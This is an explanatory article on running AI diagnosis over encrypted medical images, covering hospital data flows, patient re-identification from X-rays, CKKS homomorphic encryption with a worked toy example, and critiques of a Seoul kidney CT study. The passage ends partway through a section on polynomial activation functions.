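# Remote AI Diagnosis from Encrypted Medical Images: Patient Privacy, Accuracy and the Gap to Full Automation

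## Why hospitals send scans to remote AI, and what encrypting them could mean

Encrypted inference means running a trained AI model on data that the party running it cannot read. It would let a hospital send an X-ray to a company's servers and get back an estimated diagnosis, while the company handled only ciphertext, the unreadable form of encrypted data. Researchers have built several working versions, which differ widely in the computing they require and the privacy they guarantee. In the remote services that hospitals buy today, the company's server generally holds the image as plaintext, in readable form, while the model analyses it.

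The client is the hospital, clinic or patient that holds the image and, under encrypted inference, the secret key. The operator runs the remote AI service and its servers. The model owner holds the trained model, which consists of millions of numerical weights. The model owner and the operator are often the same company, called the vendor. If the vendor rents machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider also counts as part of the operator, because its machines hold the patient's image.

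### The route of one chest X-ray

A chest X-ray goes from the scanner into the hospital's picture archive (PACS), which automatically forwards a copy to a small server inside the hospital's network. That server removes the patient's name and other identifiers and sends the image to the AI operator over an encrypted connection. The operator's server decrypts the image, runs the model on it and returns scores or a marked-up image, which the hospital matches to the patient.

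*Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how five British public (NHS) hospitals used a remote AI program, HealthVCF from Nanox AI, to look for spinal fractures on CT scans. The hospitals removed 18 kinds of identifier on site. The data was encrypted in transit and in storage, and the analysis ran on a server in Ireland.

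The details vary between hospitals. Royal Devon University Healthcare's *Qure AI Lung Nodule System* (2025), a data protection assessment, describes how the hospital pseudonymises chest CTs (replaces the name with a code) before they go to the vendor Qure's space on Amazon's cloud. According to *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, the study lead at a London hospital that tested software from the vendor Aidoc kept a separate lookup table linking the anonymised scans to the originals. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot* describes a shared platform that takes images from hospitals, forwards each one to a suitable AI product and receives the interpreted image back.

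The operator of a remote AI service can still see scans that are encrypted "in transit and at rest", as vendor documentation often puts it. Encryption in transit protects the image on the network, but the operator's server decrypts it on arrival. Encryption at rest protects the stored file if someone steals the disk, but the server has the key because it needs to open the file.

The server needs the plaintext because a neural network does arithmetic on the image's pixel values. A typical chest X-ray model takes in a grid of 320 by 320 pixels, or 102,400 brightness values. Its first layer multiplies neighbouring values by weights and adds up the products, and later layers do the same to the results. An ordinary cipher destroys the arithmetic relations between the pixel values, so running the same operations on encrypted pixels would produce a result that decrypts to noise.

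Several methods aim to let a remote operator's AI analyse a scan without the operator seeing it. Homomorphic encryption allows encrypted values to be added and multiplied, giving the correct results after decryption. In secure two-party computation, the client and operator compute the result jointly while keeping their inputs private from each other. Confidential computing decrypts the image, but only inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. Learnable encryption scrambles the image so that an ordinary network can still train on it, usually without proof that the scrambling keeps the image secret.

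| Where the X-ray is | Who can read it in an ordinary remote service | Who can read it under encrypted inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital archive and gateway | Hospital staff | Hospital staff |
| Internet connection | Nobody between the two ends | Nobody between the two ends |
| Operator's disk | The operator, which has the key | Nobody at the operator |
| Operator's memory during analysis | The operator | Nobody at the operator |
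| Result on its way back | Hospital and operator | Hospital, and the operator only if both agreed to that |

### Why the model stays on the vendor's servers

It would be simpler to send the model to the hospital and keep the X-ray there, but vendors have a commercial reason to resist, since anyone who holds the weights can copy the product. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, 2021) describes what developers do when a hospital insists on running the model on site. They encrypt the weight files, close network ports, disable the administrator account or compile the model into a form that is harder to reverse-engineer. These measures slow copying, but they have the same weakness as encryption at rest. Here the vendor's weights are exposed instead of the hospital's scans, because the hospital's machine must at some point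 hold usable weights to run the model.

*Clinical AI in Radiology* explains why a hospital might prefer a remote service. Local deployment requires the hospital to buy graphics processors and maintain the software, while a cloud service spares it much of that work and always runs the vendor's latest version. The same review lists Viz.ai, RapidAI and Aidoc as companies whose cloud products flag strokes, blocked lung arteries and other urgent findings. Sometimes a hospital has little choice but to use the cloud. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* reports that most vendors offered only a cloud version and that installing the software on the laboratory's own servers carried high extra costs.

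The saving in effort is smaller than it sounds, though. The hospitals that Vijjhalwar and colleagues followed still had to set up a dedicated server on site, write forwarding rules and open a secure outbound connection. Data-protection approval took 5 to 13 months from the start of the project, and the first scan reached the software another 7 to 13 months later. One hospital withdrew. Its reviewers had raised concerns about indemnity and procurement as well as privacy. Elsewhere, the project waited for outside suppliers and IT staff. Better encryption would not have removed the delays that were unrelated to privacy.

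### Running the model inside the hospital

If a local model is good enough, the hospital doesn't need to hide anything from a remote operator. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, September 2026) provides the best recent evidence that local models can keep up with remote ones. The researchers built an AI agent that interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis, and they ran it on five language models. Four had openly available weights and ran entirely on local machines. The fifth was GPT-5.2, a cloud model from OpenAI that is no longer the company's newest.

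On 551 cases from real hospital records covering seven diseases, the best local model, Qwen-3.5, reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.2. The weakest local model reached 85.3%. On a harder set built from published case reports, Qwen-3.5 got 72% right.

Open weights also remove the vendor's objection, since there is no secret model to protect. A hospital that wants a text-based assistant therefore has a strong reason not to send its records anywhere, even encrypted.

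It applies only partly to X-rays. The agent worked from text, not images, and Zhang and colleagues treat image reading as a separate problem that their workflow does not automatically solve. If a hospital wants a particular commercial X-ray product, the product's owner still will not hand over the weights.

A hospital that runs the AI locally also has to supply all the computing power. To find out which diagnoses to trust, the team ran each case five times and checked whether the answers agreed. Among the half of cases with the most consistent answers, 98.9% of the diagnoses were correct, but the check required about five times as much computing from the agent.

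### Taking the name off the picture

The most common safeguard in the services above is to remove identifiers before sending the scan. But a chest X-ray can itself identify a patient. Vijjhalwar and colleagues could write that no patient-identifiable data left the hospital network because they counted names, dates and record numbers as identifying, but not the image.

Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained a network to estimate how likely two chest X-rays are to show the same person. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The publisher had replaced the names with numbers and put black boxes over any writing in the images. The network has two identical branches that each turn one X-ray into a short list of numbers, and further layers compare the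 two lists to produce the estimate. The team trained it on 800,000 pairs, half of them showing the same patient twice, and tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients who were not in the training data.

It judged 95.55% of the test pairs correctly, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.994. AUROC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A positive case here is a pair from the same patient, while in diagnosis it is a patient with the disease.

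A longer gap between scans made them only somewhat harder to match to the same patient. A version of the network that was better at catching true matches recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart.

The 95.55% figure may not carry over to a real search, because half of the test pairs were true matches and a real search would include far fewer. The network wrongly matched 889 of 50,000 pairs from different patients, or 1.8%. At that rate, comparing one known X-ray with the whole collection would produce about 2,000 false matches. The team's direct test of a search is more worrying. A second network ranked about 25,600 X-rays by their similarity to a given one, and the top result came from the same patient 99.6% of the time.

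The researchers suspected that processing marks specific to this collection might have made the task easier, so they tested the model on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, without retraining it. The top result was still correct 94% of the time. Liang (2023), in *X-ray Recognition*, later matched patients across X-rays using a model designed like a face recognition system, and cited earlier work in which models had predicted a patient's race, sex and age from the same kind of image.

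To identify the patient in an anonymous X-ray, an attacker must already have an image of that patient with a name attached, as Packhäuser and colleagues stress. It might come from a stolen disc or a leak at another clinic. An operator that receives X-rays from many hospitals is well placed to use such an image if it obtains one. Even without one, it could link an unnamed patient's visits and build up a history.

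The hospital also cannot simply blur a scan to hide the patient's identity. Maps of the matching network's attention highlighted the ribs, lungs, heart and outline of the diaphragm, which a diagnostic model also needs. With images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, smaller than the input of the chest X-ray model described earlier, the top search result was still correct more than 97% of the time.

Software can reconstruct a person's face from a head scan, but this identifier is easier to remove because other software can cut the face out of the scan. *Balancing privacy and performance* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how this removal, called defacing, affects AI performance on scans from 600 people. The study mostly ran existing models on defaced scans, so its results are more informative about using AI on such scans than about training it on them. Using AI is the relevant case for a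 hospital that sends scans to a finished product.

One study compared two tools that delete the face from scans, QuickShear and PyDeface, with mri_reface, which replaces it with an average face. In one task, a standard program outlined the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Its overlap with an expert's outline, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.98 on the original scans, 0.95 after face replacement and 0.90 after QuickShear. QuickShear also left recognisable parts of the face in 14–19% of scans and removed brain or other tissue by mistake in 5–8%.

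Wang and colleagues conclude that face replacement protects privacy while keeping AI useful, with performance within 3–5% of the original, but one of their own results seems to conflict with this. They had a model write reports on emergency head CTs, and three physicians scored the reports on a six-point scale without knowing which scans had been altered. Reports from original scans averaged 4.75, while those from face-replaced scans averaged 2.35 and those from scans altered by the two deletion tools averaged slightly less. Automatic scores, which count words shared with the real report, barely changed. If the physicians are right, even the gentlest of the three tools made the reports much worse, and the automatic scores did not reflect this.

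### Secret from whom

Some misuse of patient data begins inside the hospital. In *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, Stempniak reported in November 2026 that people had entered radiology patients' diagnoses, record numbers and examination dates into AI tools, violating the privacy policies of Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. If the tools had supported encrypted inference, it could have kept their operators from reading those entries, but it would not have stopped people with access to the records from using them in forbidden research.

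Encryption can offer a narrower, precisely defined guarantee called semantic security. It means that a ciphertext gives an attacker with no more computing power than anyone could realistically assemble no useful information about the plaintext beyond its length. Suppose the operator picks two X-rays of equal size and the hospital encrypts one of them. Under semantic security, the operator's chance of telling from the ciphertext which one was encrypted is at most negligibly better than guessing.

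This requires randomised encryption. If the same X-ray always produced the same ciphertext, the operator could recognise a repeat without reading it. A matching network like the one above would score an AUROC of about 0.5 on semantically secure ciphertexts of equal size.

The guarantee covers what the ciphertext reveals, but a complete service must also specify how the operator might behave. A semi-honest operator follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it sees. Examples include a vendor that runs the right model but quietly keeps every message for later study, and a thief who copies the server's logs. A malicious operator may also deviate from the protocol, such as by sending malformed messages to extract information or by substituting a cheaper model.

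Many practical schemes prove secrecy only against a semi-honest operator, one that follows the protocol but may try to learn about the scans from the data it handles. A hospital might reasonably assume this of a company under contract and regular audit, but the assumption is less reasonable for a service it knows nothing about. Secrecy also does not guarantee a correct result. When the hospital decrypts a result of "no finding", the encryption alone does not prove that the operator ran the model it advertised.

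### Matching the model and being right about the patient

Encrypted computation often approximates the original model, for example by rounding numbers or replacing a step of the network with an easier one, so researchers check whether the output has changed. Fidelity is how closely an encrypted run reproduces the output of the same model run without encryption. Clinical accuracy is how often the output is right about the patient, judged against a reference diagnosis such as the majority view of several radiologists.

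An encrypted model can have perfect fidelity to the original and still diagnose badly. For example, if the original calls all 1,000 X-rays in a set healthy when 100 show pneumonia, an encrypted version that gives the same answers has perfect fidelity but also misses all 100 patients.

Soin and colleagues ran a chest X-ray model with and without the protection of two-party computation. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the AUROC was 0.82 with the protection and 0.81 without, so the protection did not measurably reduce accuracy. An AUROC of 0.81 means that, given one X-ray with consolidation and one without, the model ranks them in the wrong order about 19 times in 100. Cryptography will not lower that error rate.

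Equal AUROCs do not establish fidelity either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If encryption added 0.1 to every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but patients just below the hospital's cut-off would move above it and get a different result. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the outputs with and without encryption for each image.

How much a software error matters depends on who looks at the image afterwards. In assistance, the software marks or sorts images and a clinician reads them, as with the spinal-fracture alerts from HealthVCF, which a clinician had to confirm. In drafting, the software writes the report and a doctor checks and signs it. In autonomous diagnosis, the software issues a result and people act on it without a clinician reading the image first. Regulators already permit this for a few products. A clinic in Singapore came close to it in 2025.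 When software rated a chest X-ray normal, the family doctor could act before the radiologist's report arrived, according to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. But the doctor reviewed the X-ray first, so this was still assistance.

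## Kidney CT scans classified under homomorphic encryption in Seoul

In October 2025, Asan Medical Center in Seoul announced a neural network that classifies kidney CT images as normal, cyst or tumour while they stay encrypted. The hospital's *AI Protects Patient Information While Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (2025) gives the network's AUROC as 0.97 to 0.99, about as high as an unencrypted model's. The full study appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*.

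The team used a homomorphic encryption scheme called CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song). Older schemes such as BGV and BFV calculate exactly with whole numbers, while CKKS works with decimals and adds a small error to every result (*Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption*, 2024). This suits a neural network because its weights are decimals and its answer rarely depends on the tenth digit.

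### From pixels to a ciphertext

The client first packs many pixel values into one polynomial, an expression like 4 + 7x + 2x² but with tens of thousands of terms. The packing uses a version of the Fourier transform chosen so that adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies the packed values position by position. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients can hold 32,768 values, all of which the operator can then process with a single operation.

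The coefficients are decimals, but the encryption needs whole numbers, so the client multiplies each coefficient by a large number, called the scale, and rounds the result. With a scale of 100, 0.37 becomes 37. Real scales are much larger. Machado and Idalino's 2026 benchmark on chest X-rays, *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Homomorphic Encryption*, used a scale of about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, so rounding loses almost no precision.

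Next comes the encryption. The client picks a random polynomial *a*, multiplies it by the secret key *s*, and adds the product to the scaled message along with a little random noise. The product *a·s* acts as a mask. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*), where

*b* = *a·s* + scale × message + noise.

All of this arithmetic is modular, meaning that the client divides by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeps only the remainder, as a clock does with twelve. *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity* (2026) gives the same formula, but with the mask subtracted instead of added. Because the client draws a new *a* and new noise every time, encrypting the same scan twice produces two ciphertexts that look unrelated, as semantic security requires.

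To decrypt, the client computes *a·s*, subtracts it from *b* and divides by the scale. *TETRIS* (2024) calls the scheme approximate because decryption returns the message plus an error from the noise, and nothing in the ciphertext separates the two.

### A calculation small enough to check by hand

The method fits in a small table if single numbers replace the polynomials. This example uses a modulus of 10,007, a secret of 123 and a scale of 100. Anyone could break encryption of this size, but the steps are the same as in the full scheme.

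To encrypt a pixel with the value 3, the client picks a random number, 2,000, and multiplies it by 123 to get 246,000, which leaves a remainder of 5,832 when divided by 10,007. The client adds 300 for the pixel and 2 for noise, and sends (2000, 6134). For a pixel with the value 5, it picks 4,321 and noise of −1, and sends (4321, 1611).

Suppose the first layer of the network needs twice the first pixel plus three times the second. The operator knows these weights, since it runs the model. It applies them to both halves of the ciphertexts:

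- 2 × 2,000 + 3 × 4,321 = 16,963, which leaves 6,956
- 2 × 6,134 + 3 × 1,611 = 17,101, which leaves 7,094

It returns (6956, 7094), and the client removes the mask.

| | *a* | *b* | Mask: *a* × 123, remainder | *b* minus mask, remainder | Divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel (3) | 2,000 | 6,134 | 5,832 | 302 | 3.02 |
| Second pixel (5) | 4,321 | 1,611 | 1,112 | 499 | 4.99 |
| 2 × first + 3 × second | 6,956 | 7,094 | 4,993 | 2,101 | 21.01 |

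The operator sees only the columns for *a* and *b*. The true answer is 21, and the extra 0.01 comes from the noise, which adds up to 2 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 1, or a hundredth of a unit at this scale. The calculation works because the masks add up in the same proportions as the pixels, so twice the first mask plus three times the second is the mask for 6,956. The client can therefore remove it without knowing how the operator calculated that number.

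### Why multiplication is harder

Weighted sums like this one make up most of the computation in an image network. The pixels in each sum sit at different positions in the packed polynomial, so Machado and Idalino rotate the packed values to align them. For a sum over 3 by 3 pixels, the operator makes nine shifted copies of the ciphertext, multiplies each by the matching weights and adds the products.

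Sometimes the operator also has to multiply one encrypted value by another, for instance in the polynomials that replace the network's usual activation functions, which the next section covers. Multiplying the two pixels in the example gives 302 × 499 = 150,698 and squares the scale to 10,000. But 150,698 is larger than the modulus, so only the remainder, 593, would be kept, and the client would read 0.06 instead of 15.

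With a modulus a hundred times larger, 1,000,700, the product fits and the client reads 15.07. The operator can then rescale by dividing both the ciphertext and the modulus by 100, which brings the value to about 1,507 and the scale back to 100. *nGraph-HE2* (2019) compares rescaling to dropping the least reliable digits of a decimal after a multiplication. Rescaling also returns the modulus to 10,007, so another product would overflow.

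The error has grown as well. The two pixels were off by 0.02 and 0.01, and their product is off by 0.07, because multiplication scales each pixel's error by the other pixel's value. Rescaling adds error by rounding *a*, and decryption multiplies that rounding error by the secret. With a secret of 123, the result could reach 61, or 0.6 of a pixel value, which would ruin the toy example. In the real scheme, the coefficients of the secret polynomial are all −1, 0 or 1, so the rounding adds little error.

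Multiplying two ciphertexts also produces a result with three parts instead of two, because expanding (*b*₁ − *a*₁*s*)(*b*₂ − *a*₂*s*) gives a term with *s*², as *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) sets out. The client gives the operator an evaluation key, which contains the secret in encrypted form and lets the operator reduce the result to two parts. Rotation needs separate keys. In the chest X-ray benchmark, the client had to send about 23 gigabytes of keys before the first image.

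A real network needs many multiplications in a row, so the client starts with a large modulus, and each rescaling removes part of it. Machado and Idalino start with a modulus of about 370 digits, which allows for 25 rescalings, or levels, of 47 bits each.

Using a longer modulus with a polynomial of the same length would have made the encryption easier to break, because the noise would be smaller relative to the modulus. The researchers' settings were already at about the accepted security limit for 65,536 coefficients.

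When the levels run out, the operator can restore them by bootstrapping. The operator first treats the ciphertext, whose modulus is now small, as if its modulus were large. In the toy example, a value of 2,101 would then decrypt to 2,101 plus some unknown multiple of 10,007. The operator removes that multiple by computing an approximate remainder without decrypting the value. The result encrypts nearly the same value and allows more multiplications, but the errors that have already built up remain.

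Bootstrapping is itself a long calculation. In the benchmark it used 12 of the 25 levels, leaving 13 for the network. The operator had to run it six times per X-ray, which took 30 of the total 88 seconds.

### What stops the operator from finding the key

Noise makes the answers slightly wrong, but without it the encryption would be easy to break. The corners of a CT image are usually black, so an operator can often guess some of the pixel values. If the operator knew that the first pixel in the example was 3 and the client had added no noise, *b* would be 6,132 and the mask would be 6,132 − 300 = 5,832. The operator could then solve *a* × 123 = 5,832 for the secret with one modular division. A longer secret would only require more equations of the same kind, which a computer can solve quickly.

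Noise makes each equation slightly wrong by an unknown amount. Solving many such equations together requires repeatedly multiplying and subtracting them, and the small errors soon grow large enough to obscure the answer. Recovering the secret from these noisy equations is called the learning-with-errors problem.

In the general form of the problem, the secret is a list of *n* numbers. An attacker receives many pairs (*a*, *b*), where *a* is a random list of *n* numbers. To compute *b*, each entry of *a* is multiplied by the matching entry of the secret, the products are added together with a small error, and the total is reduced modulo a fixed number. The encryption assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these pairs from pairs in which *b* is also random. If that holds, the mask plus noise looks random to the operator, and so does a ciphertext made by adding a scan to it.

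The toy example fails this test because it has only 10,007 possible secrets. An attacker could try them all on a few ciphertexts and keep the one for which every decrypted value is close to a multiple of 100. Machado and Idalino chose settings with at least 128 bits of security, meaning the best known attack on an ordinary computer would take around 2¹²⁸ steps.

Cryptographers have not proved that learning with errors is hard, but they believe it is, partly because of a result by Oded Regev. *Notes on Lattices, Homomorphic Encryption, and CKKS* (Pathak, 2022) describes how Regev showed that an efficient method for solving learning with errors would also let quantum computers solve GapSVP efficiently. GapSVP is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It involves deciding whether the closest point to the origin, other than the origin itself, is very near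 or considerably further away. Mathematicians studied lattice problems long before anyone used them for encryption, and they believe GapSVP is hard.

CKKS relies on a variant called ring learning with errors, which uses polynomials instead of the lists. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) describes it as a more structured version of the original problem, introduced for efficiency. One pair of polynomials replaces thousands of separate equations, which makes ciphertexts smaller and calculations faster. A hospital that uses CKKS has to trust that the added structure doesn't also help an attacker.

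If the assumption holds, the operator learns neither the scan nor the diagnosis, because both stay encrypted. It still knows which model it ran and how many ciphertexts it received. The guarantee also depends on the client keeping its decrypted results from the operator and other outsiders, because the noise in those results can reveal the key. A later section covers this weakness.

Asan Medical Center describes the encryption as a recognised form of post-quantum cryptography, "designated as an international standard". The post-quantum part of this claim is reasonable. Cryptographers expect post-quantum schemes to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and many of these schemes are based on lattice problems. *Application of Homomorphic Encryption in Medical Imaging* (Dutil, See and colleagues, 2021) also describes some homomorphic schemes as resistant to quantum attacks.

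The second half is doubtful. The hospital doesn't name the standard. The best-known post-quantum standards are the three that the US agency NIST published in August 2024, one for agreeing on a secret key and two for digital signatures. None of them is a homomorphic scheme, although ML-KEM, the one for key agreement, relies on a problem closely related to the one behind CKKS. The hospital may have meant that post-quantum cryptography in general now has standards, which is true but doesn't make CKKS one of them.

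### What the Asan team built

The researchers, led by the anaesthesiologist Sang-Wook Lee and the urologist Jungyo Suh, trained an ordinary network on unencrypted CT images, then applied CKKS so that it could analyse encrypted ones. The encryption protects patients whose scans are sent to the finished model, but it would not have hidden the training images from whoever trained the network.

CryptoLab, a Korean company that develops CKKS software, helped build the encrypted model. Its chief executive, Cheon Jung-hee, is a professor at Seoul National University whose surname supplies the C in CKKS, according to an interview in a Korean technology newspaper, *AI로 해킹 막아도 DB 뚫리면 끝…데이터 보안 강화해야* (박, 2026). The hospital and CryptoLab had previously worked together on a study of encrypted records from several hospitals, with Sang-Wook Lee as corresponding author.

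CryptoLab's published code, *enc-ct-diagnosis*, converts a trained network into a version that runs on CKKS ciphertexts, with examples for two common designs, VGG and ResNet. To build it from source, outsiders must ask CryptoLab for access to its encryption library, HEaaN. They can also use a ready-made package, but it works only in a limited set of environments. A company with a commercial interest in the result therefore controls part of what others would need to reproduce it. This is no reason to disbelieve the result, but it makes independent replication more valuable than usual.

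### Where the kidney images came from

The hospital reports 12,446 kidney CT scans, of which 5,077 are normal, 3,709 show cysts and 2,283 show tumours. The other 1,377 are unexplained.

The Seoul team's images almost certainly came from a public dataset. In *Vision transformer and explainable transfer learning models for auto detection*, Islam, Hasan and colleagues (2022) describe 12,446 kidney CT images that they collected from a hospital in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and posted on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. Their counts for normal kidneys, cysts and tumours are identical to Asan's. The Dhaka dataset also has a fourth class, with 1,377 images of kidney stones.

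How the team handled the kidney stone images is less clear. If they excluded them, the study used 11,069 images and the announced total is too high. If they trained on them, the announcement omits a class. A network with only three classes would have to label a kidney with a stone as normal, cystic or tumorous, and the reported AUROC does not measure how often that would mislead a doctor.

The images are also easier to classify than those a hospital handles every day. Asan calls single images scans, but a real CT study is a stack of slices, often hundreds. Islam and colleagues went through studies with a known diagnosis, picked out the images that showed it, and had a doctor and a technologist confirm each one, so people had already done the hard part of finding the right slice. Unencrypted networks classify these selected images very accurately, and the best of the six that Islam and colleagues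 tested was right 99.3% of the time.

Models for harder kidney questions do worse. *NephroNet* (Dong, Muni and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that compared a network with specialist radiologists. The network's AUROC was about 0.80 on data from outside hospitals and 0.87 on newly arriving patients.

### Whether the same patients were in both sets

Researchers test a model on images that they kept out of its training, but this test is reliable only if the training and test images come from different patients. Neighbouring slices of one kidney look nearly the same, so a network trained on one slice can classify the next correctly by recognising the patient's anatomy, without having learned much about tumours in general.

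With the Dhaka dataset, it is hard to avoid training and testing on the same patients, because Islam and colleagues removed all patient information before releasing it. They shuffled the images and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. *Explainable and reliable kidney CT image classification using self-supervised DeiT-Tiny transformer*, a 2026 study of the same images, lists among its limitations that the number of patients is unknown and that the same person may appear in both sets. Asan's announcement does not describe how the Seoul team divided the images, but the team faced the same problem because it had no patient identifiers.

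Dong and colleagues believe they solved the problem of one patient's images appearing in both the training and test sets. They agree that random splits have probably inflated earlier results, and they report that each filename contains a patient code, which they used to keep each patient's images in the same set. Their network still reached 99.97% accuracy, which would suggest that this leakage hardly matters.

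The codes in the filenames may not have grouped the images by patient. A patient code is hard to reconcile with a dataset that has no patient identifiers. The split also looks odd, because the training set contains 80% of the images in each of the four classes, to within a single image (2,967 of 3,709 cysts, for example). Patients contribute different numbers of slices, so a split that kept each patient's images together would not normally come so close to 80% in every class.

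Better evidence comes from brain scans, where researchers have traced some images to their patients. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a popular public collection of brain-tumour MRI images, partly drawn from an older release of 3,064 slices from 233 people. Of the 201 test images traced to that release, 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

*Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, also from 2026, measured how much this matters in a similar collection. When no patient had images in both the training and test sets, accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the type of model. The drop was concentrated in images that, without this separation, had a copy or another image of the same patient in the training data.

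Those figures don't apply directly to kidneys, but they show that the problem can be large enough to reduce an excellent score to a good one. Asan's 0.97 to 0.99 is best read as an upper estimate of how the network would perform on new patients.

### Whether encryption changed the answers

Leakage between the sets makes the network look more accurate than it is. It distorts the comparison between the encrypted and unencrypted versions much less, because both benefit equally. The Asan result is therefore stronger evidence that the encrypted version matches the unencrypted one than that the network is clinically accurate.

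Even so, similar AUROCs don't show that individual patients got the same answers. The chest X-ray benchmark by Machado and Idalino tested that more directly. It ran three versions of a pneumonia detector on 624 X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels: the original network, the same network adapted to the operations CKKS allows, and the adapted network running on ciphertexts.

| | Original network | Adapted, unencrypted | Adapted, encrypted |
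|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9649 | 0.9601 | 0.9601 |
| Accuracy | 85.42% | 84.94% | 84.94% |
| Pneumonia cases missed | 2 of 390 | 2 of 390 | 2 of 390 |
| Healthy X-rays flagged as pneumonia | 89 of 234 | 92 of 234 | 92 of 234 |

Encryption changed none of the 624 results. The small loss of accuracy came entirely from adapting the network, which made it flag three more healthy X-rays. Encryption's lack of effect is expected, because with a scale of 140 trillion, the noise is many decimal places too small to change a typical decision.

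The Asan team probably saw something similar. Their task also makes agreement between encrypted and unencrypted results easier to achieve, because a network that separates the classes almost perfectly gives few scores near the dividing line, where a small error could change the answer. The pneumonia detector is stronger evidence that encryption preserves a network's answers, because those answers stayed the same even though the detector performed poorly, wrongly flagging more than a third of healthy patients.

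### Size and time

Asan Medical Center reports that encryption made the images about 500 times larger, so a 100-kilobyte image would become about 50 megabytes. Such ratios are hard to compare between studies because the size of an encrypted image depends on the encryption settings and very little on the original image.

In the chest X-ray benchmark, each ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each. Each coefficient takes up 26 blocks of 8 bytes, so the ciphertext is 27.3 megabytes. Machado and Idalino report a 27,000-fold expansion because they put only one X-ray in each ciphertext, which is 1,024 pixels including the blank border they added. The ciphertext has room for 32,768 pixels, and filling it would have reduced the expansion to about 830-fold.

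The expansion figure also depends on how researchers count the size of the original image. *privateST*, a 2026 study that predicts gene activity from encrypted pictures of tissue, reports a 235-fold expansion, from 48 kilobytes to 11 megabytes, counting four bytes for each colour value. At one byte per value, as in the X-ray benchmark, the same picture grows about 940-fold. Asan's figure falls within this range, so it is not unusual.

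The hospital states that graphics processors completed all analyses within one to two minutes. Machado and Idalino needed 88 seconds for one tiny X-ray on a 12-core desktop processor without a graphics card. They cite a faster system, HyPHEN, which ran a standard 20-layer network in 37.6 seconds on an ordinary processor and 1.4 seconds on a graphics processor.

A minute or two is a tolerable wait for one image. But if the Asan figure is per image, a 300-slice CT study would take five to ten hours on the same equipment, unless the operator processed many slices at once or someone first selected the few relevant ones.

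Shrinking images before encrypting them also reduces the amount of ciphertext. *privateST* reduced each image from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64. At the original size, each of its 529 images would have needed more than 134 megabytes of ciphertext, twelve times as much as at the smaller size.

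## Chest X-rays compressed first and then encrypted

Shrinking an image before encryption saves time, but ordinary shrinking loses fine detail whether or not it matters for the diagnosis, as with the reduction to 28 by 28 pixels in the pneumonia benchmark. Kim, Jo and colleagues used a neural network to compress chest X-rays before encrypting them with CKKS in *Privacy Preserving Chest X-ray Classification in Latent Space* (2025). They measured accuracy separately for the compression, the changes the classifier needs and the encryption, which shows roughly where accuracy is lost.

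### From X-ray to encrypted score

The hospital starts with an X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 brightness values. An encoder network on the hospital's own computer compresses it into a grid of 32 by 32 points with four numbers at each point, 4,096 in all. The hospital encrypts these numbers and sends them to the operator. The operator runs the classifier on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted raw score for each of 14 labels, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The hospital decrypts the scores and converts each to a value between 0 and 1.

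The encoder comes from a type of compression network called a VQGAN. It is trained together with a decoder, which rebuilds the X-ray from the compressed numbers, and training adjusts both until the copy resembles the original. The encoder makes no diagnosis, so a vendor can give it to hospitals and keep the classifier on its own servers. An ordinary processor is fast enough to run the encoder.

### Why the activation functions have to change

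A neural network needs a step between its layers that isn't a weighted sum. Without one, all the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The usual choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To apply it, the operator would have to check whether each number is positive, which the encryption is designed to prevent. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, needs an exponential and a division, neither of which CKKS offers.

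Any formula made only of additions and multiplications is a polynomial, so the activation function has to be one. Kim and colleagues replaced ReLU with *ax*² + *bx* + *c*. The hospital applies the final sigmoid after decryption, but some of the networks also use a sigmoid between layers, which Kim and colleagues replaced with a cubic. Training sets the coefficients along with the network's other weights.

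A quadratic is a poor copy of ReLU. The closest one between −1 and 1, in the least-squares sense, is about 0.094 + 0.5*x* + 0.469*x*²:

| Input | ReLU | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 5.59 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.59 |

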